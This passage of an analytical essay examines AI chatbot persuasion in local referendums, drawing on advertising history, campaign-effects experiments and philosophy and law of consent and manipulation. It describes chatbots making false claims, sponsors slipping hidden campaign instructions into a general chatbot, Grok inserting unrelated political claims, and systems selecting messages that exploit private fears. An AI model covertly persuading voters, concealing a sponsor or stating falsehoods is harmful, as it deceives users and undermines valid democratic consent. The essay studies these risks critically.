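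Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who won the governorship of Texas, has a much stronger claim to a mandate. She campaigned for a moratorium on data centres until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, and blamed the incumbent, Greg Abbott, for the speed of construction. Anyone who followed the race could have known what she planned to do about data centres, and Abbott had ample opportunity to argue against it, though some Texans surely voted for her despite the proposed moratorium or without having heard of it.

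### Why the defeats are weak evidence about AI persuasion

Flock's loss and the ballot results are good evidence that well-funded campaigns for AI can fail, but much weaker evidence about whether a tailored chatbot could have won, because hardly anyone tried one. The data centre groups mostly bought advertisements and paid people to spread their message. Flock also used conventional publicity. In a leaked guide obtained by 404 Media, the company teaches police officers how to promote its cameras, and one critic said the techniques include steering conversations away from mass surveillance and towards procedure.

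Sponsors did use AI in the emails to officials, but there it helped people who already agreed express their views. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Velez and colleagues measured how much a chatbot can change the views of people who disagree or are unsure. The events in Knox County and Cleveland provide no evidence about that effect.

Chatbots probably couldn't have changed the results of many of the votes anyway. Janesville's measure passed with 62.82%, so its opponents would have needed to lower support by almost 13 points to defeat it. If talking to a chatbot shifted support by 21 points, the most that the earlier experiments suggest, the chatbot would have had to reach about 61% of voters. Around 1% of voters have replied to campaign chatbots that text them. If the effect had faded to 8 points by election day, reaching every voter in the city would not have been enough.

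There was also no control group. Data centres might have lost by more without the advertising, or by less if residents resented outsiders telling them what to build.

AI-written letters were also part of a campaign that got the result it wanted. California Environmental Voters, an advocacy group, says the platform CiviClick used AI to generate more than 20,000 public comments against proposed clean-air standards in Southern California, and that the campaign helped defeat the standards. Advocates allege that the campaign attributed comments to residents without their consent, and they have asked prosecutors to investigate. Officials might have rejected the standards without any comments. But 20,000 comments are much harder to dismiss than the 20 or so emails each council member received in Cleveland, where Harsh spotted the pattern by filling in the form himself.

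## Where the comparison with mid-century advertising holds and fails

The comparison between AI persuasion and the advertising of Bernays's time is alarming only if that advertising worked, and the evidence that it did is weak. Much of that evidence came from people who sold the methods. Sociologists who followed voters through the 1940 presidential election found that the campaign changed few minds.

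### Freudian interviews and an invented experiment

Ernest Dichter relied on hidden desires far more than Bernays did. He was a psychologist who had practised psychoanalysis across the street from Freud in Vienna before moving to New York in 1938. To get his visa, he told an American consular official in Paris that psychoanalysis could uncover the real reasons for people's choices, especially as consumers. Horowitz notes in *The Birth of a Salesman* that Dichter later called this the best sales pitch of his life.

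Dichter's approach, known as motivational research, replaced questionnaires with long conversations. When he asked people about bathing, they almost always said they bathed every day, according to Time's *Psychoanalysis in Advertising*. When he asked when they most liked to bathe, some said Saturday night, and children said Christmas or their birthday. Time concluded that a soap company should present bathing as fun instead of a duty. Dichter concluded that people still thought of bathing as washing away sins, according to the encyclopedia entry *Dichter, Ernest*. He advised Procter & Gamble to use the slogan "Be smart and get a fresh start with Ivory soap". If the same interviews could support two different advertisements, they probably hadn't revealed one hidden motive that decided what people bought.

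The entry calls the Ivory campaign a classic, but a slogan can become famous without selling more soap than another slogan would have. Horowitz also warns against relying too much on Dichter's autobiography, because many of its claims are boastful.

The magazine journalist Vance Packard took the persuaders' claims seriously. In *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957), he warned of large-scale efforts to direct people's habits and purchases with insights from psychiatry, "often with impressive success". He applied the warning to politics too, in a part of the book that includes a chapter called "The Engineered Yes". The book had three million copies in print by 1975. Mark Crispin Miller explains in his introduction to a later edition that, before Packard, many Americans thought advertising was obvious nonsense that a sensible person could ignore. Packard's readers had to consider that it might work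 on them without their noticing, though a warning that secret methods work is also good publicity for anyone selling them.

The most famous secret advertising method was a hoax. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed that sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola jumped after he flashed "eat popcorn" and "drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen during the film *Picnic*, each for 1/3,000 of a second, too briefly for anyone to notice. American broadcasters banned the technique the following year. *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, from the advertising agencies' trade association, the 4A's, describes a demonstration for regulators and members of Congress. They saw nothing, as intended, and one senator joked that he wanted a hot dog. Vicary kept changing his story when pressed for evidence, and finally admitted that he had fabricated the results.

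*Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* (Ornes, 2008) quotes a milder confession from 1962, that Vicary had collected too little data to be meaningful. It also mentions newer research suggesting that subliminal messages could work after all, but Vicary's experiment doesn't support that idea.

### How little campaigns changed votes

Paul Lazarsfeld had taught Dichter statistics in Vienna and recommended him for his first American job. His own research suggested that persuasion was much harder than Dichter's clients might have hoped. In 1940 Lazarsfeld and his colleagues repeatedly interviewed about 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, during the presidential race between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. In *The People's Choice* (1944), Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet reported that the campaign had reinforced the existing leanings of about half of these voters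 and converted only about 8%. People mostly read and listened to their own side. They also mentioned political conversations more often than radio or newspapers. The researchers thought a friend had an advantage over a broadcaster because a friend can change approach when the listener resists.

Critics of this "minimal effects" view replied that both campaigns might have had large effects that cancelled out. A randomised experiment largely avoids that problem, because a rival campaign doesn't know which voters are in the treatment group and so can't direct its reply only at them.

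*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments from the 2016 presidential campaign, in which 34,000 Americans saw either real campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, a difference that chance could explain. The effects were similarly small for Democrats and Republicans, and for advertisements that attacked a candidate and those that praised one.

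The estimates for some weeks were much larger. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* gives the largest as 0.43 points, for an advertisement tested just before the election. But the weekly estimates varied no more than expected by chance, so a researcher who had tested only that advertisement might have overestimated its effect.

These experiments measured the effect of one extra advertisement in a campaign that broadcast hundreds of thousands, so they can't show the effect of the whole campaign. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested advertisements at a larger scale, showing them more than 1.1 million times. They measured actual votes in each precinct and again found a small effect.

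Personal contact did no better in general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones, in which campaign workers talked to voters at their doors. Its best estimate is that mail, phone calls and visits close to an election change the choice of about 1 in 800 voters. Contact many months earlier changed opinions, but the effect disappeared before election day. Kalla and Broockman argue that by then most voters have heard both sides and can follow their party.

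In ballot measures, by contrast, voters had no party labels to guide them, and campaign contact shifted support by 3.2 percentage points on average. Twelve of the 23 estimates behind that figure come from a single study of mailings, so it may not apply everywhere. Still, a local vote on a data centre resembles these contests much more than it does a presidential race, so even leaflets and visits might change the result if the vote is close.

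An AI conversation looks powerful against these benchmarks. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion on basic income by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, about as much as one campaign advertisement moved opinion of a candidate. A single overt conversation moved opinion on basic income by 0.49 points. If basic income is treated as a ballot proposal, this is the 21-point change described earlier, more than six times the average for real ballot campaigns. Some of the gap probably comes from the survey setting.

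### A computer model of voters in 1960

Campaigns used computers to target voters long before language models existed. Edward Greenfield, an advertising man, founded the Simulmatics Corporation in 1959, and it worked for John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign the next year. Its researchers used about 100,000 voter surveys to create 480 types of voter. One type was "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female", according to The New Republic's *The Anti-Democratic Origins of Voter Prediction*. They also sorted political issues into 52 groups, according to an essay by the historian Jill Lepore, excerpted by History News Network. The campaign could then ask how each type of voter would respond to something Kennedy might do.

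Simulmatics advised Kennedy on whether to talk about being Catholic. The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine* (2018) quotes the company's advice that "the net worst has been done". Simulmatics expected open bigotry to win him support from Catholics and from others who disliked prejudice, so he had little to gain by avoiding the subject.

A good adviser could have said this without a computer, and Lepore considers most of the model's results common sense. The model's reputation owed a lot to publicity. According to a review of Lepore's book in Business Standard, a magazine article about the machine caused a scandal after the election. The article's author had edited the company's reports and soon received a share in the business. Spicer (2020), in *The People Machine*, a history for the Computer History Museum, says the public condemned the project almost universally, but that its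 findings were probably not much use for changing behaviour.

Simulmatics used a computer to decide what Kennedy should say, but he still said it in public, where Protestants and Catholics could hear the same speech. Cambridge Analytica collected data on more than 80 million Facebook users for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The Saturday Evening Post reports that Chris Wylie, after leaving the company, compared the older kind of campaign to a message in the public square and Cambridge Analytica's to a whisper in each voter's ear.

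### What conversation changes

Cambridge Analytica still had to prepare its messages in advance. A chatbot can respond to objections as they arise, an advantage Lazarsfeld saw in a friend. But that doesn't guarantee success. Canvassers can respond to objections too, and those in Kalla and Broockman's experiments rarely changed anyone's vote in a general election.

AI models can also tailor messages to individuals rather than to 480 voter types, but personal data added very little to their persuasive effect in the large British experiments.

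Language models also seem to persuade mainly by argument, while Dichter distrusted the reasons people gave for their choices. But some mid-century advertisements gave sensible reasons to buy, and a chatbot can persuade through affection. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) describe Xiaoice, a companion chatbot with 660 million users by 2020, designed to maximise the length of its conversations. They imagine a user asking a virtual partner what to have for dinner and being recommended a restaurant that has paid for the mention. Such a recommendation would be closer to Bernays's methods than to a policy debate.

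The labor required is a clearer difference. A canvasser can visit only so many homes in an evening, but once a campaign has set up a chatbot, each extra conversation takes a little computing and no extra staff. Burtell and Woodside point out that this could remove nearly all human labor from persuasion. That would also remove a check on campaigns, because volunteers usually have to believe in a cause before they will knock on doors for it. A developer with no local support could have a chatbot talk to every willing resident.

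A chatbot campaign can also measure its effects more easily. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?* notes that a candidate can't run one real campaign and another as a control group. But a company running thousands of chats can randomly vary the chatbot's instructions and survey people afterwards to see which worked best. Canvassers have already benefited from this kind of testing. *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), by Kalla and Broockman, describes a group that ran early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state, using the results to choose whom to visit gained the group 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than its usual method.

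### Answering a claim made in private

The more serious difference is that a chatbot's claims are harder for outsiders to check. Suppose the developer in Janesville says in a television advertisement that its data centre will create 2,000 permanent jobs. Opponents can see the claim, ask for the calculation and reply to the same town. A reporter can compare it with the company's application to the council. If a chatbot makes that claim to one resident, opponents may never know there is anything to correct. The chatbot could also tell another resident that there will be few permanent jobs, and therefore little traffic, without either resident noticing the contradiction.

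The advertising that worried Packard hid its method of persuasion, but the advertisements were public. When a chatbot argues openly for a sponsor, the resident knows that someone is trying to persuade them and can question the argument, but nobody else can hear it. This privacy weakens Bernays's argument from competition even when the sponsor is disclosed.

Political persuasion has always been partly private. Campaigns have long used letters, phone calls and home visits, and neighbours repeat rumours. But many people usually receive the same leaflet, and canvassers tend to share a script, so an opponent who obtains one copy knows roughly what voters are hearing. A saved chat with an AI reveals much less, because the next person's chat may contain different claims.

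Recipients can still make a conversation public, as Ashley Smith did in Knox County. But the offer she received was obviously one-sided. A resident who gets a polite, plausible answer about water use has less reason to share it.

A stronger objection is that voters hear the other side anyway. Opponents can argue that data centres raise electricity bills without seeing a transcript, and a resident who has heard that argument can put it to the chatbot. Kalla and Broockman cite research in which hearing both sides limited, and often eliminated, the effect of presenting an issue in a particular way. Privacy alone doesn't make persuasion powerful either, since doorstep conversations are also private.

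This objection works well for familiar arguments, but less well for a specific false figure that opponents have not heard and so can't correct. Privacy may therefore win a campaign few extra votes while making it more likely that some people vote based on an error nobody had a chance to correct.

### When an AI company's product does the persuading

An AI company has a conflict of interest when people consult its chatbot about AI. American Tobacco needed Bernays, a group of marchers and cooperative newspapers to promote smoking outdoors, and any of them could have refused to help or exposed the plan. A voter who wants to know whether a data centre will raise electricity bills might ask a chatbot made by the company that will use the building, and the company could then persuade the voter through the product itself.

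Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because AI companies have more reason to steer users on it than on an issue like abortion. Companies can influence a chatbot's answers through its training or its hidden instructions. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. This showed that a chatbot could push a political theme on people who had not asked about it, but it is not evidence that a company has steered users for profit.

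The claims in Grok's answers were easy to spot because they had nothing to do with the questions. A slight bias in an answer to a voter's question about a data centre would be much harder to notice, because it would be on topic. The answer might leave out a cost or describe an uncertain benefit as likely.

Bias may also arise without anyone ordering it. Burtell and Woodside count a change of belief as AI persuasion even if the designers never intended it. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model was sentient, though Google had not meant to convince him. Similarly, an AI company's staff might notice and fix unfair criticism of data centres in their model's answers sooner than unfair praise, so the answers could drift in the company's favour.

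Newspapers had conflicts of interest like this long before AI. An owner with land beside a proposed factory could print editorials in favour of building it. But every reader saw the same editorial, and a rival paper could point out what the owner stood to gain. A chatbot user can seek a rival opinion from another company's chatbot. This should help when companies have different interests, as some do on AI regulation. It helps less with data centres, because all the companies that build large AI models need them.

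A conflict of interest doesn't make an answer wrong. A company might train its chatbot to be fair about data centres, and the chatbot might give better information than the developer's opponents do. But a voter can't tell from one fair-sounding answer whether the company has trained it that way, and the company's assurance is not independent evidence.

### Hidden sponsors, borrowed authority and money

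Mid-century publicity and AI campaigns are most alike in how their sponsors hide, as in the cigarette march and the Knox County texts. AI makes hiding the sponsor cheaper, because a front group no longer needs staff to answer everyone who replies.

Sponsors can also still borrow authority. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes an experiment in which people compared advertisements made by AI and by humans. People preferred the AI versions by 18 points overall, by 26 points when the advertisements appealed to authority, and by 25 when they appealed to what other people think. The AI versions had no advantage when the advertisement said that a product was scarce, perhaps because that tactic alerts people that someone is selling to them. Preference for the AI versions fell by 21 points when people detected that AI had made them. People may prefer an advertisement without buying the product, so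 these figures are weak evidence about sales, but they do suggest that AI can imitate the signs of authority well. A model can adopt an expert's tone without consulting an expert, whereas Bernays had to find real doctors to recommend bacon.

Money remains an advantage, though AI may change what it buys. Burtell and Woodside expected persuasive power to shift towards groups with money, data and technical expertise. Cheap chatbots could also help a residents' association that can't afford canvassers, particularly now that small models can persuade nearly as well as some large ones. But the association would still have to reach voters. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) found that campaigns can't easily predict which political advertisements will persuade, but that experiments help them find out. The gains from this testing go mainly to campaigns that can afford to show the best advertisements to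 large audiences.

### What a chatbot can do that a poster cannot

A defender of AI persuasion could fairly reply that a chatbot can also answer voters' questions, which a poster can't. A resident who sees "Good jobs for Janesville" on a billboard could ask a chatbot how many jobs there would be, how long they would last, and who would get them. The chatbot can also explain unfamiliar terms in the planning documents and correct mistakes. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a larger effect than their own overt conversation had on views of basic income. If the corrections are accurate, those people end up better informed as well as persuaded.

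This is an advantage over the advertising that Packard criticised, and it makes a blanket objection to AI persuasion hard to defend. How much a voter gains depends on which mistakes the chatbot corrects. Suppose one resident wrongly believes the data centre will drain the town's wells, and another wrongly believes it will employ thousands of people permanently. The developer has a reason to have its chatbot correct the first resident but not the second. Even if everything the chatbot said were true, residents as a group would still end up with too favourable a view of the project.

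The developer could instruct its chatbot to correct both mistakes and to give the best case against the project when a resident asks for it. The technology allows this, but the developer would probably lose some votes.

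## When influence makes a person's consent invalid

If a developer leaves the second resident's mistake uncorrected, it may win her vote while she still expects thousands of permanent jobs. Whether her consent to the project is valid depends on how she came to be wrong and how much the mistake mattered to her. Philosophers and courts have argued mostly about cases involving patients, buyers and sexual partners, and some of their answers fit voters badly.

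### What each defect must do to a decision

Coercion has the clearest test. *Consent Under Pressure* (Millum, 2013) argues that a threat invalidates consent only if it is both controlling and illegitimate. A threat is controlling when nobody could reasonably expect the victim to resist it. A robber's "Your money or your life!" is controlling, but a threat to mock the victim is not. In Millum's example of a legitimate threat, a woman tells her idle boyfriend that she will break up with him unless he pays rent. He may feel he has no choice, but the money he pays is hers because she has every right to leave. By the same reasoning, a developer who warns Janesville that it will build in another state if it loses the referendum is not coercing voters, because it has no duty to build in Janesville. An employer who threatened to sack workers for voting no would be coercing them if it could find out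 how they had voted.

Incapacity means that a person's own condition makes them unable to consent, regardless of what anyone else has done. *Not What I Agreed To*, a philosophy paper about deception, gives the examples of a toddler and someone too intoxicated to make decisions. Most adults who know nothing about AI are far from incapacitated in this sense, and so was Bernays's average American with six years of schooling.

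Missing information makes consent invalid when someone had a duty to provide it. Dougherty's *Deception and Consent* treats medical consent this way. A physician who must tell patients about a risk breaks that duty whether she hides the risk or lies about it. Duties to inform are much less clear in a referendum. A developer may have to describe its water use in a permit application, but few people think its chatbot must also present the case against the project unprompted.

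Dougherty defines deception as intentionally causing someone to form a false belief, which includes misleading statements as well as lies. Failing to correct an existing false belief does not count, so the developer has not deceived the resident who already expected thousands of jobs.

Some deception is compatible with valid consent. Somebody leasing out a car may bluff about the lowest price she would accept, but the customer may not pay with counterfeit money. English and American law has traditionally treated sexual consent as invalid if a lie concerned the act itself, but not if it concerned only the reasons for agreeing to it. Applied to a referendum, that test would invalidate the consent of residents who believed a lie that voting "yes" would block a data centre, but not of those who believed an invented number of jobs. Dougherty notes that the distinction doesn't matter in other areas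 of law. If somebody uses fraudulent inducements to win a property deal, for example, the law will typically treat the deal as void.

Dougherty, in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, proposes a stricter rule, under which a lie invalidates consent to sex whenever it hides a deal-breaker, a fact that would have put the person off. He discusses Ana Margarita Martinez, who married a fellow Cuban dissident in Florida and later saw him on television in Havana, revealed as a spy. She sued the Cuban government, arguing in part that the fraud had invalidated her consent to sex, and won millions of dollars after Cuba declined to contest the case. Dougherty's rule supports her argument, but it also covers a lie about income, if income mattered enough to the person deceived. Bromwich and Millum, in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, agree with his verdict on sexual deception but find the implications of his explanation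 extremely implausible. Jubb, in *Consent and Deception*, argues that deceptions differ in seriousness and need not seriously undermine consent.

Dougherty also distinguishes two explanations of why deception matters, and the difference is important for chatbots. A "duty-first" explanation is based on whether the person seeking consent broke a duty, such as the duty not to lie about a product's critical features. An "awareness-first" explanation is based on what the person giving consent needed to know, regardless of how she came to be mistaken.

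The chatbots in the British experiments made many unplanned false claims. By Dougherty's definition, a sponsor whose chatbot gives a resident a wrong figure for water use has not deceived her, because it did not intend her to believe something false. On the awareness-first approach, her consent may still be invalid. But it would be equally invalid if she had misread an accurate figure, and every electorate includes many people who have made similar mistakes. The duty-first approach therefore suits votes better. It can still cover the chatbot's error, because a sponsor that knows its chatbot often gets facts wrong plausibly has a duty to check what it tells people.

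### Three accounts of manipulation

Manipulation is the least settled of the five defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative, including guilt trips, exaggeration, nagging and making someone doubt her own judgement. According to the entry, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent but agree much less about which influences are manipulative.

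*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". One of its examples is a report by journalists that Facebook let advertisers reach teenagers when they felt "worthless". A teenager who sees an advertisement then knows that it is an advertisement, but not why it appeared at that moment.

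Nagging is a counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. A teenager who asks for a new phone every day for a month hides neither the pressure nor its purpose, yet the parent who gives in may reasonably feel manipulated. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator must hide an intention, not the influence itself, but the teenager doesn't hide that either.

On another group of accounts, manipulation bypasses or subverts reason. Taken literally, "bypassing" describes something like the subliminal advertising that James Vicary falsely claimed to have tested. This definition is far too narrow, because none of the ten tactics on the list bypasses the target's reasoning entirely. A looser definition, which covers any influence that does not work through reasons, is too broad. It would include a graphic picture of what smoking does to the body, which may frighten a smoker without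 telling him anything new but is not obviously manipulative.

In the philosopher Massimo Renzo's more careful version, a manipulator uses the target's reasoning against her by intentionally interfering with her efforts to respond to the reasons she has. On this view, the frightening picture is acceptable if smoking is as dangerous as the picture suggests. But it is hard to say which reasons count. If a resident mostly cares about her electricity bill and a campaign gets her to think about national security instead, critics and supporters of the campaign will disagree about whether it has distracted her or reminded her of something important.

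In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), the political theorist Robert Goodin gave a two-part test for manipulation. It asks whether an interference is deceptive and whether it goes against the "putative will" of the people subject to it, meaning what they would presumably want. The second part excludes a magician's tricks, because the audience has paid to be fooled. City Ethics' *Summer Reading* notes that Goodin catalogued many kinds of political manipulation but found only a few "ethically worrisome". Its reviewer disagrees with that judgement.

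Honest pressure is a counterexample to Goodin's test. Suppose a canvasser truthfully tells a woman that all the other households on her street have signed a petition for the data centre, then stands on her doorstep with a pen until she signs too. He hasn't deceived her, but "manipulation" is a natural word for what he did.

### One AI system and four messages

A single example makes the accounts easier to compare. Suppose a county is holding a referendum on an AI system that would answer emergency calls and decide who gets an ambulance first. The company that sells the system wants a yes vote and tries to influence four residents, each in a different way.

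A farmer lives at the end of a long rural road. The company knows his address and tells him, truthfully, that a trial of the system shortened ambulance waits in remote areas. A shopkeeper reads the false claim that the system has never missed a heart attack, though a neighbouring county has published a report on 11 it missed. A widow has told nobody that she is afraid of dying alone, but the company infers this from her online searches and sends her a true story about a woman whose emergency call went unanswered. A man on a low-salt diet asks a general-purpose chatbot for recipes. The company has paid for a hidden instruction, so the chatbot adds, truthfully, that fewer heart patients die in counties that use AI to handle calls.

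| Message | Hidden influence? | Subverts reasoning? | Manipulative by Goodin's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True argument chosen for the farmer | Probably not | No | No |
| False claim read by the shopkeeper | Doubtful, as she could check it | Yes | Yes |
| True story aimed at the widow's fear | Yes | Only if the danger is remote | Probably not |
| True argument hidden in the recipe chat | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

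The farmer does not know that his address determined what he read, but that alone does not make the message manipulative. Otherwise, almost any targeted leaflet would be. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) add that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions. Living far from an ambulance station is a good reason for the farmer to care about the result, not a weakness of this kind. The message would be more troubling if the system shortened waits in the country by lengthening them in town, and the company told him only about the shorter waits.

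The shopkeeper's case is hard for the hidden-influence account to explain, because she knows the company is trying to persuade her and could find the neighbouring county's report with a short search. A defender of the account could say that the falsehood is hidden from her while it influences her, but that is true of every successful lie. Whether or not it counts as manipulation, a false claim about a safety record is deception about a critical feature of the product, and it can invalidate her consent.

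The accounts differ most on the widow's case. Everything she reads is true and she can see that it is an advertisement, so the answer to Goodin's first question is probably no. On the hidden-influence account, this is clearly manipulation, because the company found a private fear of hers and used it without her knowledge.

On Renzo's account, the answer depends on how often the county's present system fails to answer calls. If it misses one call in 50, the story draws her attention to a real danger that the new system might reduce. If it misses one in a million, the company has got her to base her vote on a risk she would be right to ignore. This account seems the best guide to whether her consent is valid, since it is about how the story affected her decision. She may have a separate complaint about her privacy even if the danger is real. The philosopher Sophie Gibert goes further and holds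 that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, such as the right to privacy.

The man asking about recipes gets an argument that would be unobjectionable on a billboard, but he sees no sign that somebody with a stake in the vote put it there, so he has no reason to be on his guard. The message is wrong by Goodin's test because the chatbot gives a false impression of what it is doing, and few people would want their diet questions used for campaigning. But if the remark makes no difference to his vote, it can hardly invalidate his consent, although the chatbot's owner has still wronged him. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, hidden remarks like this had almost no effect on opinion, so they may invalidate very few votes even though they are the practice most people would find most offensive.

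### Manipulation without a manipulator

Perhaps nobody at the company ever saw the widow's message. A program might have generated thousands of messages, tested them and kept the ones that moved opinion. Most definitions of manipulation mention an intention, and the program probably doesn't have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses to this problem: dropping the requirement of intent, saying that technology manipulates only in a looser sense, and blaming designers who took too little care over how their system would influence people.

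The philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method reveals reasons to them. This definition fits the British experiments in which a second model picked the most persuasive of several draft replies, because the choice did not depend on whether a reply gave the listener a good reason.

Still, a careless method can produce an excellent argument. If the program sent the farmer the true message only because it had worked on other farmers, Klenk's account would count against the company, but the farmer would have the same reason to vote yes. Klenk's account is therefore more useful for judging sponsors than for deciding whether a particular person's consent is valid.

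### When the state gets the permission and a company did the deceiving

The company influences these four residents, but their votes give authority to the county. Consent is usually invalid when the person who receives it used force or fraud to get it. It is less clear whether consent is valid when the recipient is innocent.

Most philosophical work on this problem concerns threats. In one of Millum's cases, a man threatens to beat a woman unless she gives $500 to someone else, who knows nothing about the threat. Once she is safe, she asks for the money back. Millum thinks the recipient ought to return it, because the decision was not really hers and so her consent was invalid. He is less sure what should happen if the recipient has already spent the money, since the threat has then harmed two people.

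In other cases, consent can seem valid even though a third party's threat prompted it. A man who hires a bodyguard because somebody has threatened him still owes the bodyguard her fee, and *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (Enoch, 2024) assumes that his consent is valid. *Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (Gerver, 2021) argues that the validity of such consent depends largely on whether its recipient offered every option it had a duty to offer, and none that it had a duty not to offer. *Consenting Under Coercion* (Bajaj and Tomlin, 2023) argues that such consent can be partially valid but not fully valid.

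According to Williston's *The Law Of Contracts*, a third person's fraud generally gives the deceived party no right to cancel a contract. One exception is when the deceiver was, or claimed to be, an agent of the person who benefits.

Under later law, the outcome depends partly on what the beneficiary knew. In *Nunes v. De Faria*, a court held that one defendant's misrepresentation counted against another who had not made it. The court quoted a 1932 rule under which a third person's fraud makes a transaction voidable if the other party "has reason to know" of it before giving anything of value in good faith. The current version is section 164 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. The deceived party can cancel unless the other side acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the deception, and either gave something of value or materially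 relied on the deal.

Under this rule, whether the shopkeeper's consent in the referendum is valid would depend on the county as well as the company. If the county's health department had read the report on missed heart attacks, the county had reason to know the company's claim was false. If county officials then repeated the claim in a voters' guide, they would be deceiving her themselves. Similarly, once Ashley Smith had told officials about the texts, Knox County's commissioners had reason to distrust the letters they received.

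The rule works less well when the deception happens in private. "Reason to know" generally covers what a sensible person would infer from facts they already have, with no duty to look for more, so a county has no reason to know what a chatbot told one resident. A company could therefore protect the county's claim to innocence by hiding its campaign from the county. To prevent this, the rule for votes would probably have to be stricter than the rule for contracts and require the county to have taken reasonable steps to find out.

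### How votes differ from contracts

A buyer who discovers a fraud can cancel her own contract without affecting anyone else's, but the shopkeeper cannot withdraw her vote, because the ballot is secret and nobody can identify hers. Undoing it would require annulling the whole referendum, including the votes of people who were not deceived. Whether her vote is defective is a separate question from how many defective votes it takes to invalidate the result.

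The county also gives nothing in exchange for a yes vote, and in that respect it resembles someone who receives property as a gift. A passage in *Nunes v. De Faria* says that such a person "is deprived of nothing" when a court corrects the mistake behind the gift. But a county that wins a referendum may hire staff, sign contracts and close its old call centre, and after a year or two other residents also depend on the result. The county is then much like Millum's recipient who has spent the money, except that reversing the result would burden other people too, including the shopkeeper herself.

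Courts also tolerate more from campaigners than from sellers. The University of Zurich quotes the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's rule on false statements by private campaigners. The court accepts that such statements can distort a vote, but it reasons that freedom of expression protects them, that exaggeration and even falsehood are hard to avoid, and that voters can judge the claims for themselves. It therefore annuls a vote because of such statements only with the greatest restraint and after very serious violations. A car dealer who lied about a car's mileage would be unlikely to succeed with the argument that the buyer should have recognized the lie.

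The same court was stricter when the government supplied the false information. *Swiss court overturns result of 2016 marriage tax referendum over misleading claims* (Kennedy, 2019) reports that voters had narrowly rejected tax breaks for married couples, with 49.2% in favour. Voters had been told that the existing rules penalised 80,000 two-income couples. In 2018 the government raised the figure to 454,000, according to The Local, and in April 2019 the court annulled the vote, saying that an accurate figure could have changed such a close result. Here the misinformation came from the government that was acting on the voters' decision, not from a third party.

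In the ambulance example, the company isn't purely a third party either, because the yes vote gets it a contract. Even if the county is innocent and may rely on the result, the company can't tell the shopkeeper that she agreed to its product, since its false claim produced her agreement.

### Whether any campaign could pass

One objection is that ordinary politics would fail all of these tests. Campaigns choose flattering facts, play on fear and avoid unwelcome questions. Swissinfo reported that, after the Swiss ruling, the newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung called deliberate misleading by parties and lobbyists "par for the course" in campaigns before votes. If such behaviour invalidates consent, perhaps no electorate has ever consented to anything, and a theory that implies this doesn't help us judge AI.

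Consent can be valid without an ideal conversation, so part of the objection relies on too strict a standard. Millum takes from earlier writers on medical ethics the standard that a decision must be "substantially noncontrolled", which allows a good deal of pressure. It easily allows the farmer's message and most speeches, posters and leaflets.

The usual reply to the harder cases is that defects come in degrees. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no sharp boundary. Features such as secrecy and the exploitation of psychological weakness make an influence more manipulative, but none of them is necessary or sufficient by itself. Cohen also does not think manipulation is typically bad, since people use mild forms of it all the time to put each other at ease. On this view, a campaign poster with a smiling family may be slightly manipulative and the message to the widow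 strongly so.

But a county either installs the system or does not, so someone eventually has to turn a matter of degree into a yes or no. Doctors face the same problem, and they ask for more careful consent to an operation than to a blood test. It seems reasonable to treat votes similarly and accept more exaggeration in a campaign over a new park than in one over a system that decides who gets an ambulance. The size of the lie should matter too. If the system had missed one heart attack instead of 11, the claim that it had never missed any would still be false, but would be much less likely to have misled the shopkeeper about anything she cared about.

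This reply lets a sponsor aim to stay just within whatever limit a community sets, and a chatbot that adjusts its messages by trial and error may be good at doing so. But treating every defect as invalidating consent would protect voters even less, because every campaign would fail that standard and a sponsor would have no reason to behave better than its rivals.

### Whether disclosure repairs consent

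Bromwich and Millum separate the requirement that one side disclose the relevant facts from the requirement that the other side understand them. A sponsor that labels its messages to address these defects can meet the first requirement without meeting the second.

A dispute over a 2025 Swiss vote illustrates the gap. Swiss law generally requires campaigns to report contributions on an official website at least 30 days before a vote. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court reasoned that interested voters could have been expected to check this free site for information about a contribution from the telecoms company Swisscom. That may be a fair way to decide how soon a voter had to complain. On a duty-first approach, publication might even be all that a sponsor owes. But a voter who never visited the site learned nothing from it, so on an awareness-first approach, publication would not improve her consent.

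Disclosure would most help the man asking for recipes. If the chatbot said, "The next sentence is an advertisement from a company that sells this system," he could discount the argument as he would any other advertisement. Disclosure would do little for the shopkeeper, because she already knows who is speaking. She needs a correction that reaches her before she votes.

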